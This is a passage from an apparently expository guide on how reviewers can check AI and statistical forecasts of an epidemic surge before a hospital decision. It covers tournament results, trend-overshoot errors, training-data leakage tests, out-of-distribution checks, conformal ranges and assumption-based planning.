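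The scores in the table are for a team that pools the forecasts of several top bots, but an authority would probably buy access to one. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, according to Metaculus, and nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. By summer, only four of the ten did. Adding more bots doesn't help indefinitely, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

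### Objections to the claim of parity

The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that results may shift as more questions resolve and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the estimate with a direct comparison.

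Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, raises further objections in *Not So Fast* (2026). It argues that some "market" questions can largely be answered from existing datasets. Climate records, for example, go a long way towards answering whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The systems may also owe part of their accuracy to market prices they can see. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. A system that repeats a good market price will score well, but there is no market price to repeat for a new infection in one region.

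The complaint about the 2024 baseline doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. This makes it better evidence than ForecastBench that the two groups forecast almost equally well, although it compares them on only about a hundred questions a season.

Neither contest provides much evidence about distant events. In the spring tournament, every question resolved between January and May. This matters little in the hospital case, where the authority needs to know about the next few months. It matters more that typical spring questions were about familiar kinds of events, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Tesla has published delivery figures for years, and lawyers and bankers know how a listing proceeds. Good Judgment says its clients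 bring it new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with sparse data. A system could do badly on all of those and still have an excellent average in a tournament that contains few of them.

The institute answers part of this by saying that market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events. But an election is also a one-off event, and forecasters can learn from thousands of earlier elections. The parity results justify taking a leading system's 10% forecast seriously as a starting point, but they can't show how well it forecasts an infection with ten doubtful precedents.

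### Fast growth that suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models do not forecast better on every kind of question. The exception they found is close to the hospital case. They tested 29 models, the most capable being Claude Opus 4.6, on series that grow faster and faster and may then turn. They ranked the models by a general index of capability and measured how this ranking correlated with forecast accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

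The researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission and cases fell. The language models saw 60 time steps of the rising phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62, compared with +0.61 on series that grew linearly and then crashed in the same way. A sudden crash therefore causes the problem only when faster-than-linear growth comes before it.

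Artificial epidemics that always turn could exaggerate the weakness, so the researchers also used real U.S. measles records from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. They included all 1,339 state seasons with adequate data, regardless of severity. Given 12 weeks of counts, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but worse forecasts 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

More capable models detect exponential growth sooner and project it further. They raise the upper end of their forecast range but barely move the lower end, so the upper end is far too high when growth stops.

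Whether this counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score checks a forecast at one threshold, such as whether admissions will exceed 500. Merrill and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared error at every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below *z*, *y* is the outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 when *z* is at or above *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

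Suppose two models each give a 30% chance that admissions will exceed 500, and the outcome is 300. Both have a Brier score of 0.09. But one model's 90th percentile, the level it gives admissions a 90% chance of staying below, is 900, and the other's is 9,000. The researchers scored each percentile with a measure called pinball loss. When a 90th percentile is above the outcome, the loss is a tenth of the gap between them, which gives 60 for the first model and 870 for the second. When it is below the outcome, the loss is nine-tenths of the gap. If admissions had reached 8,000, the first model's loss would have been 6,390 and the second's 100.

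The high upper end has some value because it tracked the peaks of severe measles seasons better, but ordinary seasons were far more common, and the overshoot in those outweighed the gain. The decline at 20 weeks did not appear under the Brier score at the usual threshold. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (correlation +0.45) but worse on long-range numerical forecasts of the same worlds (−0.42). Merrill and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for language-model forecasters rely on yes-or-no or threshold scoring, which would miss the problem. The institute plans to add questions to ForecastBench that ask for percentiles.

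These correlations may not apply directly to commercial forecasting systems. The models were given only numbers and did not search the news, and most of the experiments kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. More reasoning might not solve the problem, since the decline in the strategy game was steeper among models that reasoned at greater length. Newer models have also appeared since, but in tests within one family, Llama 3.1, a larger model and further training after the initial stage each made the errors worse.

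Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Adding one sentence to identify the numbers as data on a communicable disease raised the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but the models may have remembered how that pandemic went, which would not help with a new infection. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. On one Brazilian series, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

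Unlike the AI weather models in the previous section, which forecast records too low, these language models forecast the typical wave too high. A region has far more beds than it normally needs, so the chance of a surge depends on the upper end of the forecast, where the overshoot occurs. A model that extends the growth too far could put a 10% chance at 20% and lead the authority to open a hospital it doesn't need. An epidemiologist can check whether the forecast allows for the things that end a wave, such as immunity, caution and restrictions. They will often be unsure when these will take effect, but they can reject a forecast that leaves them out.

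### Patterns that no longer hold

A base rate helps only while the process that produced it continues. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three forecasts by agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 in which that process did not continue.

The European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two to three months during 2025. In two runs, the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year, but none came. The earlier amendments had been building up to a deadline in mid-October, and a comprehensive package in September had dealt with it. The agent had found this out and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed a pause as contrary to the established pattern.

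Another question was whether Argentina's peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. The peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave a probability of 85%. The agent mentioned in a single line that an election was six days away and the government was ahead. The government won, the peso rose by about 10% the next day, and its loss by year-end was about 5%.

The agent also gave only a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because turnout had not reached that number since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. The races in between had been uncompetitive, but this one had a strong independent candidate, and turnout in its primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

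These cases show how the error happens but not how often. The author found them by looking through failed forecasts, and even a well-calibrated forecaster's 95% forecasts should fail one time in twenty. He reports seeing this mistake more often than its opposite, but that is an informed impression rather than a measured rate. The end of a pattern is also much easier to see once the outcome is known.

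In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most tournament questions, but it could be harmful in the fourth week of an outbreak.

Recent news doesn't always make a model's forecasts more accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 150 questions with and without up to ten news extracts. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%. Each category had only 25 questions, so both changes amount to seven answers and the exact figures mean little.

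In one of their examples, a model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would probably not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after processing headlines that called a rise likely. In another, a model correctly identified MATS as an academic programme that takes applications in March, then mistook it for a trucking show because of its search results. A model could make both mistakes when forecasting a new infection that has a provisional name and is the subject of many rumours.

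A reviewer can't fix these errors with a standard correction, because some forecasts lean too heavily on history and others on the latest headlines. The reviewer can instead ask what produced the pattern and whether that cause is still present. In the Iran case, someone who asked why the EU kept amending its sanctions would have found the deadline. The agent had the same facts, so the reviewer would have helped by weighing them correctly.

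FutureSearch has also examined whether systems check for ways they might be wrong. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, summarises the company's paper *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. An AI judge read the explanations for forecasts on 1,367 questions and ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by their prominence in each. One habit is the pre-mortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. It was among the top three habits in 37.8% of explanations from the best system, FutureSearch's own, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

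The best system also forecast more accurately, but Schwarz says the company doesn't know whether the pre-mortems caused this. The system's explanations include a section for the strongest arguments on each side, so the layout may account for part of the gap. A written explanation also may not show what led to the number. Still, when a forecast of a new event comes without an account of how it could fail, the reviewer has good reason to ask for one.

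### Forecasting the effects of a decision

The authority wants to know whether a surge will come, how many patients would die if it opened the hospital, and how many would die if it didn't. The last two questions call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens.

Tournament results may not carry over to conditional questions. A November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested such questions about a year earlier. The AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions and seemed to partly misunderstand them. The staff thought that current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and would improve gradually, but would not guess whether they were better or worse than an average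 intelligent person. The institute was still working on a new benchmark, with results expected within months, so this assessment of current systems is expert opinion rather than a test result.

An accurate conditional forecast can still point to the wrong decision. Suppose a severe epidemic wave kills 500 people in a region without a temporary hospital, a mild wave kills 100, and opening a hospital saves 50 lives in either case. Suppose also that hospitals opened in eight of ten regions with severe waves and two of ten with mild waves. Average deaths are then 370 in regions that opened a hospital and 180 in regions that didn't. A system that learned from this record could correctly forecast more deaths where a hospital opens, even though every hospital saved lives.

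A causal forecast has to compare the same region with and without the hospital. One approach is to ask for many conditional forecasts that hold the severity of the wave and other factors constant. Ten factors with two values each give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

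Checking causal forecasts is difficult because the authority can't go back and make the other choice. The institute is using Freeciv, the strategy game in which Merrill and colleagues found the decline at longer range. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This would show whether systems can separate cause from coincidence in the game, but not whether they have left out an important factor in a real outbreak. Local staff may know why some regions opened hospitals and others didn't, which is the information needed to correct a misleading comparison.

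### Distant events and the progress of AI

Almost all the evidence on how well AI systems forecast decades ahead is indirect. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested people, not AI systems. Preseen's system gave 8.8% on Alexander's question about respiratory infections, close to FutureSearch's 7%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on the exact wording. This consistency is reassuring, but all three forecasts could rest on the same mistaken assumption, and the outcome won't be known until 2040. Alexander thinks superforecasting systems would easily beat the average person at predicting long-term changes in society, though perhaps not a thoughtful expert.

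Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner, and Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year, and the post counts this forecast among the failures. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, and one did. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The professionals still had a nominal lead in the summer results, so that projection could still prove right.

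Experts disagree about whether the misses reveal a flaw in the method. Ten independent events that each had a 5% chance would all happen about once in ten trillion attempts. But if a single cause, such as unexpectedly fast gains in general ability, led to all ten, the chance of the whole set could be close to one in twenty, and the misses could be a single piece of bad luck. Other experts think the usual method, which starts from a historical base rate and adjusts it slightly, doesn't suit a field where change keeps accelerating. No one has properly tested either explanation.

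Asking a system to adopt a different outlook doesn't seem to help. According to the institute's experts, a system told to assume rapid AI progress raises all its AI-related probabilities without working out what rapid progress would imply. An official who asks a system to "assume the worst" about an infection could likewise get higher numbers throughout and no reasoning about transmission or hospital beds. It would be more useful to specify the assumption, for instance that each patient infects three others, and check that every later step follows from it.

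## Checking whether a case lies outside the model's experience

A forecast of 10% looks the same whether it rests on ten thousand similar cases or on ten. The official in the hospital example can learn more by counting the similar outbreaks in the model's data, comparing the new outbreak with them, testing the model on past outbreaks, and checking how often outcomes fell within its stated ranges. Counting comes first because it takes minutes and often shows that there is too little data for the more elaborate checks.

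### Counting the comparable cases

One surge in ten outbreaks gives an exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) of about 0.3% to 44.5% for the true rate of surges. The upper end is the rate at which a result as low as one in ten becomes very unlikely. If *p* is the true rate, the chance of one surge or none in ten independent outbreaks is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

and this falls to 2.5% when *p* is 44.5%. At the lower end, the chance of one surge or more is 2.5%. An analyst who computes intervals this way for many problems will capture the true rate at least 95% of the time.

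The 16.7% threshold for opening the hospital is well inside the interval, so ten outbreaks are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below it. If surges kept occurring in 10% of outbreaks, the authority would need about 130 outbreaks to bring the interval's upper end below the threshold. It still has to act on some estimate, but a reasonable change of method could easily alter the decision. An analyst who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the ten outbreaks, gets (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 16.7%, which equals the threshold. That starting point probably gives too much weight to high rates.

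Narrowing the reference class makes the interval wider. With only the five most similar outbreaks, one of which had the surge, it runs from 0.5% to 71.6%. The calculation also assumes that the outbreaks were independent. If three outbreaks in the full set were successive waves of one epidemic, the number of independent outbreaks is closer to eight. An epidemiologist's judgment is a better guide to whether outbreaks were independent than a formula is.

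Someone should also ask how the ten outbreaks got into the record, since people may never have written up the ones that stayed small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in forecasting questions that researchers build from news reports, which rarely cover events that, as expected, did not happen. If small outbreaks are missing, the true rate of surges is lower than the rate in the record.

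When an event has never occurred, the observed rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. The "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true rate, and this equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Ten outbreaks without a surge would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to 30% (26% by the exact calculation). The authority would need about 18 outbreaks without a surge to bring the limit down to its threshold.

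### Measuring how unusual the inputs are

The simplest test of the inputs is a range check. The reviewer asks the developer for the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and looks for new values outside that range. If cases in the ten outbreaks grew by 10% to 60% a week and cases of the new infection are growing by 80%, the model is extrapolating.

A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance catches many of these by measuring how far a case is from the average of the training data, allowing for the way inputs vary together:

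*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of inputs for the new case, *μ* is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose infections and admissions had a correlation of 0.9 in past outbreaks. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average in a new outbreak, the distance is about 1.5. If infections are 1.5 standard deviations above average and admissions are 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own.

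The analyst can learn what counts as far by leaving out each old outbreak in turn and measuring its distance from the rest, though with only ten outbreaks this test is crude. The formula fails with ten or more inputs, because Σ then has no inverse, and it is unreliable even with far fewer. So someone who understands the disease has to pick the two or three inputs that matter most.

With more data, an analyst can train a classifier to tell new records from old ones. The new outbreak is one case, but it may involve thousands of patients. The analyst mixes their records with an equal number from earlier outbreaks, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. Accuracy of about 50% means the classifier has found no difference, while 90% means the groups differ, and the inputs it relies on show where. Often the difference is trivial, such as a date or a new way of coding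 symptoms, so the analyst should remove those fields and try again.

All these tests check only the inputs, so they can miss a case where the inputs are ordinary but their relation to the outcome has changed. Patients with the new infection might be the same age as earlier patients and arrive at the same rate, but stay for 14 days rather than 7. Forty admissions a day would then fill 560 beds instead of 280. No test of ages or admissions would detect this, but a ward doctor might notice in the third week that hardly anyone was going home. This private information is especially useful because it shows the reviewer which part of the forecast to change.

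A case can also be far from the training data without making the forecast worse. The unusual input may have little effect on the outcome, or the model may have learned about the same process from another region, as the AI weather models apparently did before the Dubai storm.

### Testing the model on whole episodes

A backtest can show how well a model performs in new conditions only if the analyst holds out the right data. Analysts often hold out random rows, such as one day in ten from every outbreak. The model can then do well on a Tuesday because it has learned from the Monday and Wednesday of the same outbreak, even if it can't forecast. Holding out a whole outbreak is closer to the authority's problem. The analyst trains the model on nine outbreaks, gives it the first four weeks of the tenth, compares its forecast with what followed, and repeats this for each outbreak.

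The analyst should test the model on past cases held out of its training data, chosen so that they are new to the model in the same way as the present case. If the infection is new, the analyst should hold out every outbreak of one earlier virus, and if the region is new, whole regions. The cyclone experiment that removed every strong storm from the training data was a test of this kind.

In the hospital case, the test is informative even though the forecast is only a base rate. When the analyst leaves out the outbreak that had the surge, the other nine have a base rate of 0%, so the method assigns a 0% chance to the only surge on record. When the analyst leaves out any other outbreak, the forecast is 11%. The average Brier score is 0.111, compared with 0.09 for a constant 10% forecast chosen with knowledge of all ten outcomes. One surge is too little evidence to reject the method, but the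 record contains no evidence that the method can predict a surge.

A backtest must also use the figures people had at the time. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and note that many databases no longer show the original figures. Health agencies also revise case counts as late reports arrive. A model tested on the final counts has an advantage it will not have in week four of a real outbreak.

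### Checking whether a language model already had the answer

Language-model forecasters need an additional check because their training text may describe how past events turned out. Telling a model to ignore that knowledge doesn't remove it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Of these questions, 201 resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data ended.

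If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, as human forecasters did. Instead it closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores, ranging from 33% for politics and geopolitics questions to 91% for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that models retain heavily reported events more firmly. If so, a famous epidemic would be a poor choice for a backtest.

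A comparison of two models makes it unlikely that the older questions were simply easier. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 resolved within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better), although the two were about equally accurate on questions that were new to both. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem, because about 98% of them did not refer to later events.

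A reviewer can look for this kind of leakage by changing the date in the prompt. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia gave three open-weight models real figures for American growth, inflation and interest rates and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the true date, and the other said it was February 2030. Apart from the figures supplied, both versions told the model to use no knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the true date. A model that followed this instruction should have produced the same forecasts from both prompts.

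All three models failed, and the differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the models saw the figures for November 2008 with the true date, they usually described the start of a recession and forecast lower values than when the date was given as 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev then ran a second test with the cutoff moved to the forecast date, and the models failed again. That result is harder to interpret because a model may legitimately have more background knowledge about 2008 than about 2030. Failing either test is a warning rather than proof, since a model's forecasts may change with the date for unrelated reasons.

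The authority could run a similar test by giving the model data from the first four weeks of a past outbreak, once with the real name and dates and once with invented ones. A large difference between the two forecasts would suggest that the model remembers the outbreak, though a disease's name also carries legitimate information about how it spreads.

Web search can also leak later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to look for pages published before each of 393 resolved questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse. Some pages had changed since their publication date, and others had a sidebar linking to recent news. For example,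 a health agency's page from the first week of an outbreak might now include the final death toll.

The researchers then tested a model on 93 questions for which at least one page gave away the answer. With pages that did not leak the answer, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.108. An AI model judged which pages leaked, and its ratings exactly matched human annotators' ratings for 76% of a sample. To avoid such leaks, *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a frozen copy of public Reddit posts and lets the model read only those written before the forecast date.

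The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question, asked in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could be resolved earlier only if she had died. Similarly, if an analyst in 2026 includes "Will this outbreak end before 2030?" among the resolved questions, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model's training data may include events after its official cutoff, so they recommend leaving a gap of a few months after that date or using only events after the model's release.

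Many developers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why this is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because models legitimately know more about the period just after their training data ends than about later periods. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because the two effects can offset each other.

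Even a partial leak can distort a backtest substantially. Suppose a surge occurred that a model would have given a 10% chance without leaked information, and the leak moved its forecast halfway to the true outcome, to 55%. Its Brier score would fall from 0.81 to about 0.20, three-quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the outcome. Leaks can improve scores most when outcomes are surprising, and those are the cases in which the authority most needs a test free of leaks.

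Zhang and Stadie recommend checking backtests for leakage by looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. With these methods they found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5. They found none at the dates they tested in five models that the simple check would have flagged, though they could have missed small leaks. The cleanest test is still to forecast events that have not happened yet. Alur and colleagues did this with live prediction markets, and also screened their backtests for leaks. The authority can start by asking the system to forecast next week's admissions.

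### Testing the stated range

The 10% has no range to test, but a model that forecasts weekly admissions usually gives one. Conformal prediction is a way to build such a range from a model's past errors, whatever the model is. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the standard version:

1. Set aside some past cases for calibration and fit the model to the others.
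2. Forecast each calibration case and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, take the error in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration cases. With 99 cases, this is the 90th.
4. Subtract that error from the new forecast and add it to the forecast to get the two ends of the range.

If the model forecasts 340 admissions and the 90th-smallest error is 60, the range is 280 to 400. The method works if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The 90% figure is an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so ranges based on one unlucky set can miss more than 10% of the time.

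A 95% range needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer, the required position in the ranked list of errors is past the largest one. The authority has only ten outbreaks, and the analyst needs some of them to fit the model, so this method can't give a finite 95% range for an outbreak's peak. A supplier who offers one must be relying on another assumption, such as that errors follow a bell curve, and the reviewer can ask what it is.

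Weekly figures provide more cases, although neighbouring weeks resemble each other. According to Stocker and colleagues, this does little harm if the series is stable and the resemblance fades quickly. Distribution shift is much more damaging. In one of their simulations, the average of a series rose by one standard deviation of its random noise just after calibration ended, and the standard 90% ranges then contained only about 84% of outcomes. Calibrating on only the latest 50 points lowered this to 81%, because all of those points came from before the shift. Weighted versions of the method can correct for a shift of a known form, but *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes that the form is usually unknown for time series.

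Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the range after each outcome. It uses a working miss rate, *α*ₜ, which starts at the target *α* and changes by the rule

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *m*ₜ)

where *m*ₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the next range. A hit raises it to 10.1%, which narrows the range slightly. In the simulation with the sudden shift, this kept coverage close to 90%.

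Its guarantee covers only the average over time. After *τ* forecasts, the share of misses is at most *α* + (*α* + *γ*)/(*γτ*). With the same settings, this limit is 10% plus 11/*τ*. After four weekly forecasts the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and it takes 220 weeks to come within five percentage points of the target. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no method can keep the chance of a miss below a target for each finite range without assuming something about how the world might shift. The forecaster has to set the range before seeing the outcome, and an unforeseen change can move the outcome far outside it. An electricity grid operator can accept an occasional miss if the average is right, but the health authority needs the range to hold in one particular month.

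### When several models agree

People often run several models, or one model several times, and treat the spread of the forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. The spread shows only where the models differ. If each of *n* models has a typical error of *σ* and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* √[1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*)]

Suppose five models each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is still typically off by 9.6 points, but the forecasts typically differ from it by only about three. The reviewer would see forecasts that agree closely, even though their average is nearly as unreliable as any single forecast. The AI weather models that missed the same records showed this pattern.

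Repeated runs of one language model have even more in common. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable because a run might miss a key fact, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate or produce an odd answer. Averaging several runs removes much of that instability, but if every run finds the same ten outbreaks, the average depends on those ten as heavily as any single run does.

Wide disagreement is more informative than close agreement. Alur and colleagues first asked a language model to weigh the competing forecasts and produce a final number, but it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. Having a model identify what the forecasts disagreed about and search for the answer was more useful. A reviewer can do the same. If one run gives 30% and the others about 10%, the higher figure may be based on a report that the other runs missed, or on a confusion between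 two diseases.

Agreement between forecasts is stronger evidence when they use different methods and data, such as a simulation of how an infection spreads and a statistical model of past hospital admissions. A doctor's estimate can also count as separate evidence if the doctor made it before seeing the model's forecast.

### Warning signs and how they mislead

None of these warning signs justifies an override unless someone can name a reason for it. Several of them may also share a cause. A change in testing rules, for example, could push an input outside its range and make the forecasts inaccurate for several weeks.

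| Warning sign | What it can miss | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The interval from past cases contains the decision threshold | Past cases that are not really comparable | With few cases it nearly always happens, even when the estimate is right |
| An input is outside the training range | Odd combinations of ordinary values | An input that hardly affects the outcome |
| The Mahalanobis distance is large | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | A poor estimate of how the inputs vary together |
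| A classifier can tell new cases from old | A changed relation, or a difference too small to find in a few new cases | Dates, new software or new coding rules |
| The model does much worse on held-out episodes than on random rows | A kind of novelty that no past episode contained | One peculiar episode among very few |
| A language model's forecast changes with a fake date or name | Leaks that affect both versions equally | Sensitivity to dates, or useful knowledge that the real name brings |
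| Outcomes fall outside the stated range too often | A break that has not happened yet | Bad luck, or one temporary disturbance that lasts several weeks |
| Models or runs disagree widely | An error that all of them share | One faulty run |

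## Reviewing the assumptions behind a forecast

A forecast can pass every check of its data and still be misleading if it answers the wrong question or relies on something that is about to change. Reviewers can look for such assumptions with very little data, and local staff often know relevant facts that are missing from the model.

### Assumptions behind the 10%

A review starts with the wording of the question the forecast answers. Suppose the 10% is the probability that patients will outnumber beds on any day in the next three months. A shortage on a single day would then count as a surge, although it would cost far less than 60 million, and a wave that peaked in the fourth month would not count. The 10% could be accurate for that question but of little use for the decision.

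Language-model forecasters often write their own smaller questions, so they can also introduce errors that the official doesn't see. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes an informal test in which four chatbots drafted forecasting questions about the war in Ukraine. Gemini's questions required exact casualty counts that nobody has. Claude's set a 50% threshold for sanctions with no way of measuring them, and Grok's often could not be settled until long after the fighting ended. Adler works for Good Judgment, so he has a stake in the result, and newer models may do better.

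The quantity in the forecast may also differ from the one that matters. If a region has 600 free beds but only enough nurses for 450 patients, its hospitals are full at 450. Admissions are a poor measure of need in a crisis, since hospitals can't admit people they have no room for. If a model is trained on admissions, its data will level off just when the shortage begins.

The choice of reference class is an assumption too, and the reviewer should ask who picked the ten outbreaks and whether they already knew which one had the surge. Using old outbreaks also assumes that treatment, immunity and hospital practice still work as they did then. The failed forecast about EU sanctions on Iran shows that a pattern can stop holding once its cause is gone.

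Reviewers can easily overlook what other people did in the past cases. Suppose that one of ten past outbreaks led to a surge, and that in three of the other nine the local authority prevented one by adding beds just in time. Without those beds, there would have been four surges in ten. For an authority that now wants to know the risk of doing nothing, the base rate would be 40%.

### Assumption-based planning

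RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding such assumptions while helping the U.S. Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explain that the Army had been extrapolating trends to a likely future world, which works badly in very uncertain times. Their method begins with an existing plan and asks what it relies on. It has five steps:

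1. List the important assumptions.
2. Find those that could fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

An assumption is important in this sense only if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Army's assumption that it would have allies was not important, because it would operate in much the same way alone, even though it had spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan made little sense without them. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed these important assumptions "load-bearing". The ones to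 worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could overturn them in time to matter.

The researchers found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, eight of them unstated. They looked for choices, such as a preference for attack over defence, and asked what would have to be true for each choice to be right. They also noted where the plan had no fallback. Dewar suggests giving the finished list to an outsider and saying it has every load-bearing assumption anyone could think of, which encourages the outsider to add one that seems obvious.

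Some assumptions look like facts. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks. The number sounds exact, but it is a judgement because analysts could count the tanks only indirectly. A figure of 600 available beds may also be a judgement if it comes from a telephone survey in which each hospital decided for itself what "available" meant.

There is little evidence that the method improves decisions. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove it works, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's examples are anecdotes from his own practice. In one, from late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. I think the method is still worth an afternoon of the authority's time,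 because it can expose a mistake that no statistical test would find.

### Flip points

For numerical assumptions, the reviewer can calculate how wrong each one would have to be to change the conclusion. The value at which the conclusion reverses is the flip point. Suppose the authority's planners expect 20,000 people to be infected at once and 2% of them to need a bed. They then need 400 beds and have 600, so they conclude that existing hospitals will cope. Each flip point below assumes that the other two values are right:

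| Assumption | Planners' value | Flip point |
|---|---|---|
| People infected at once | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who need a bed | 2% | 3% |
| Available beds | 600 | 400 |

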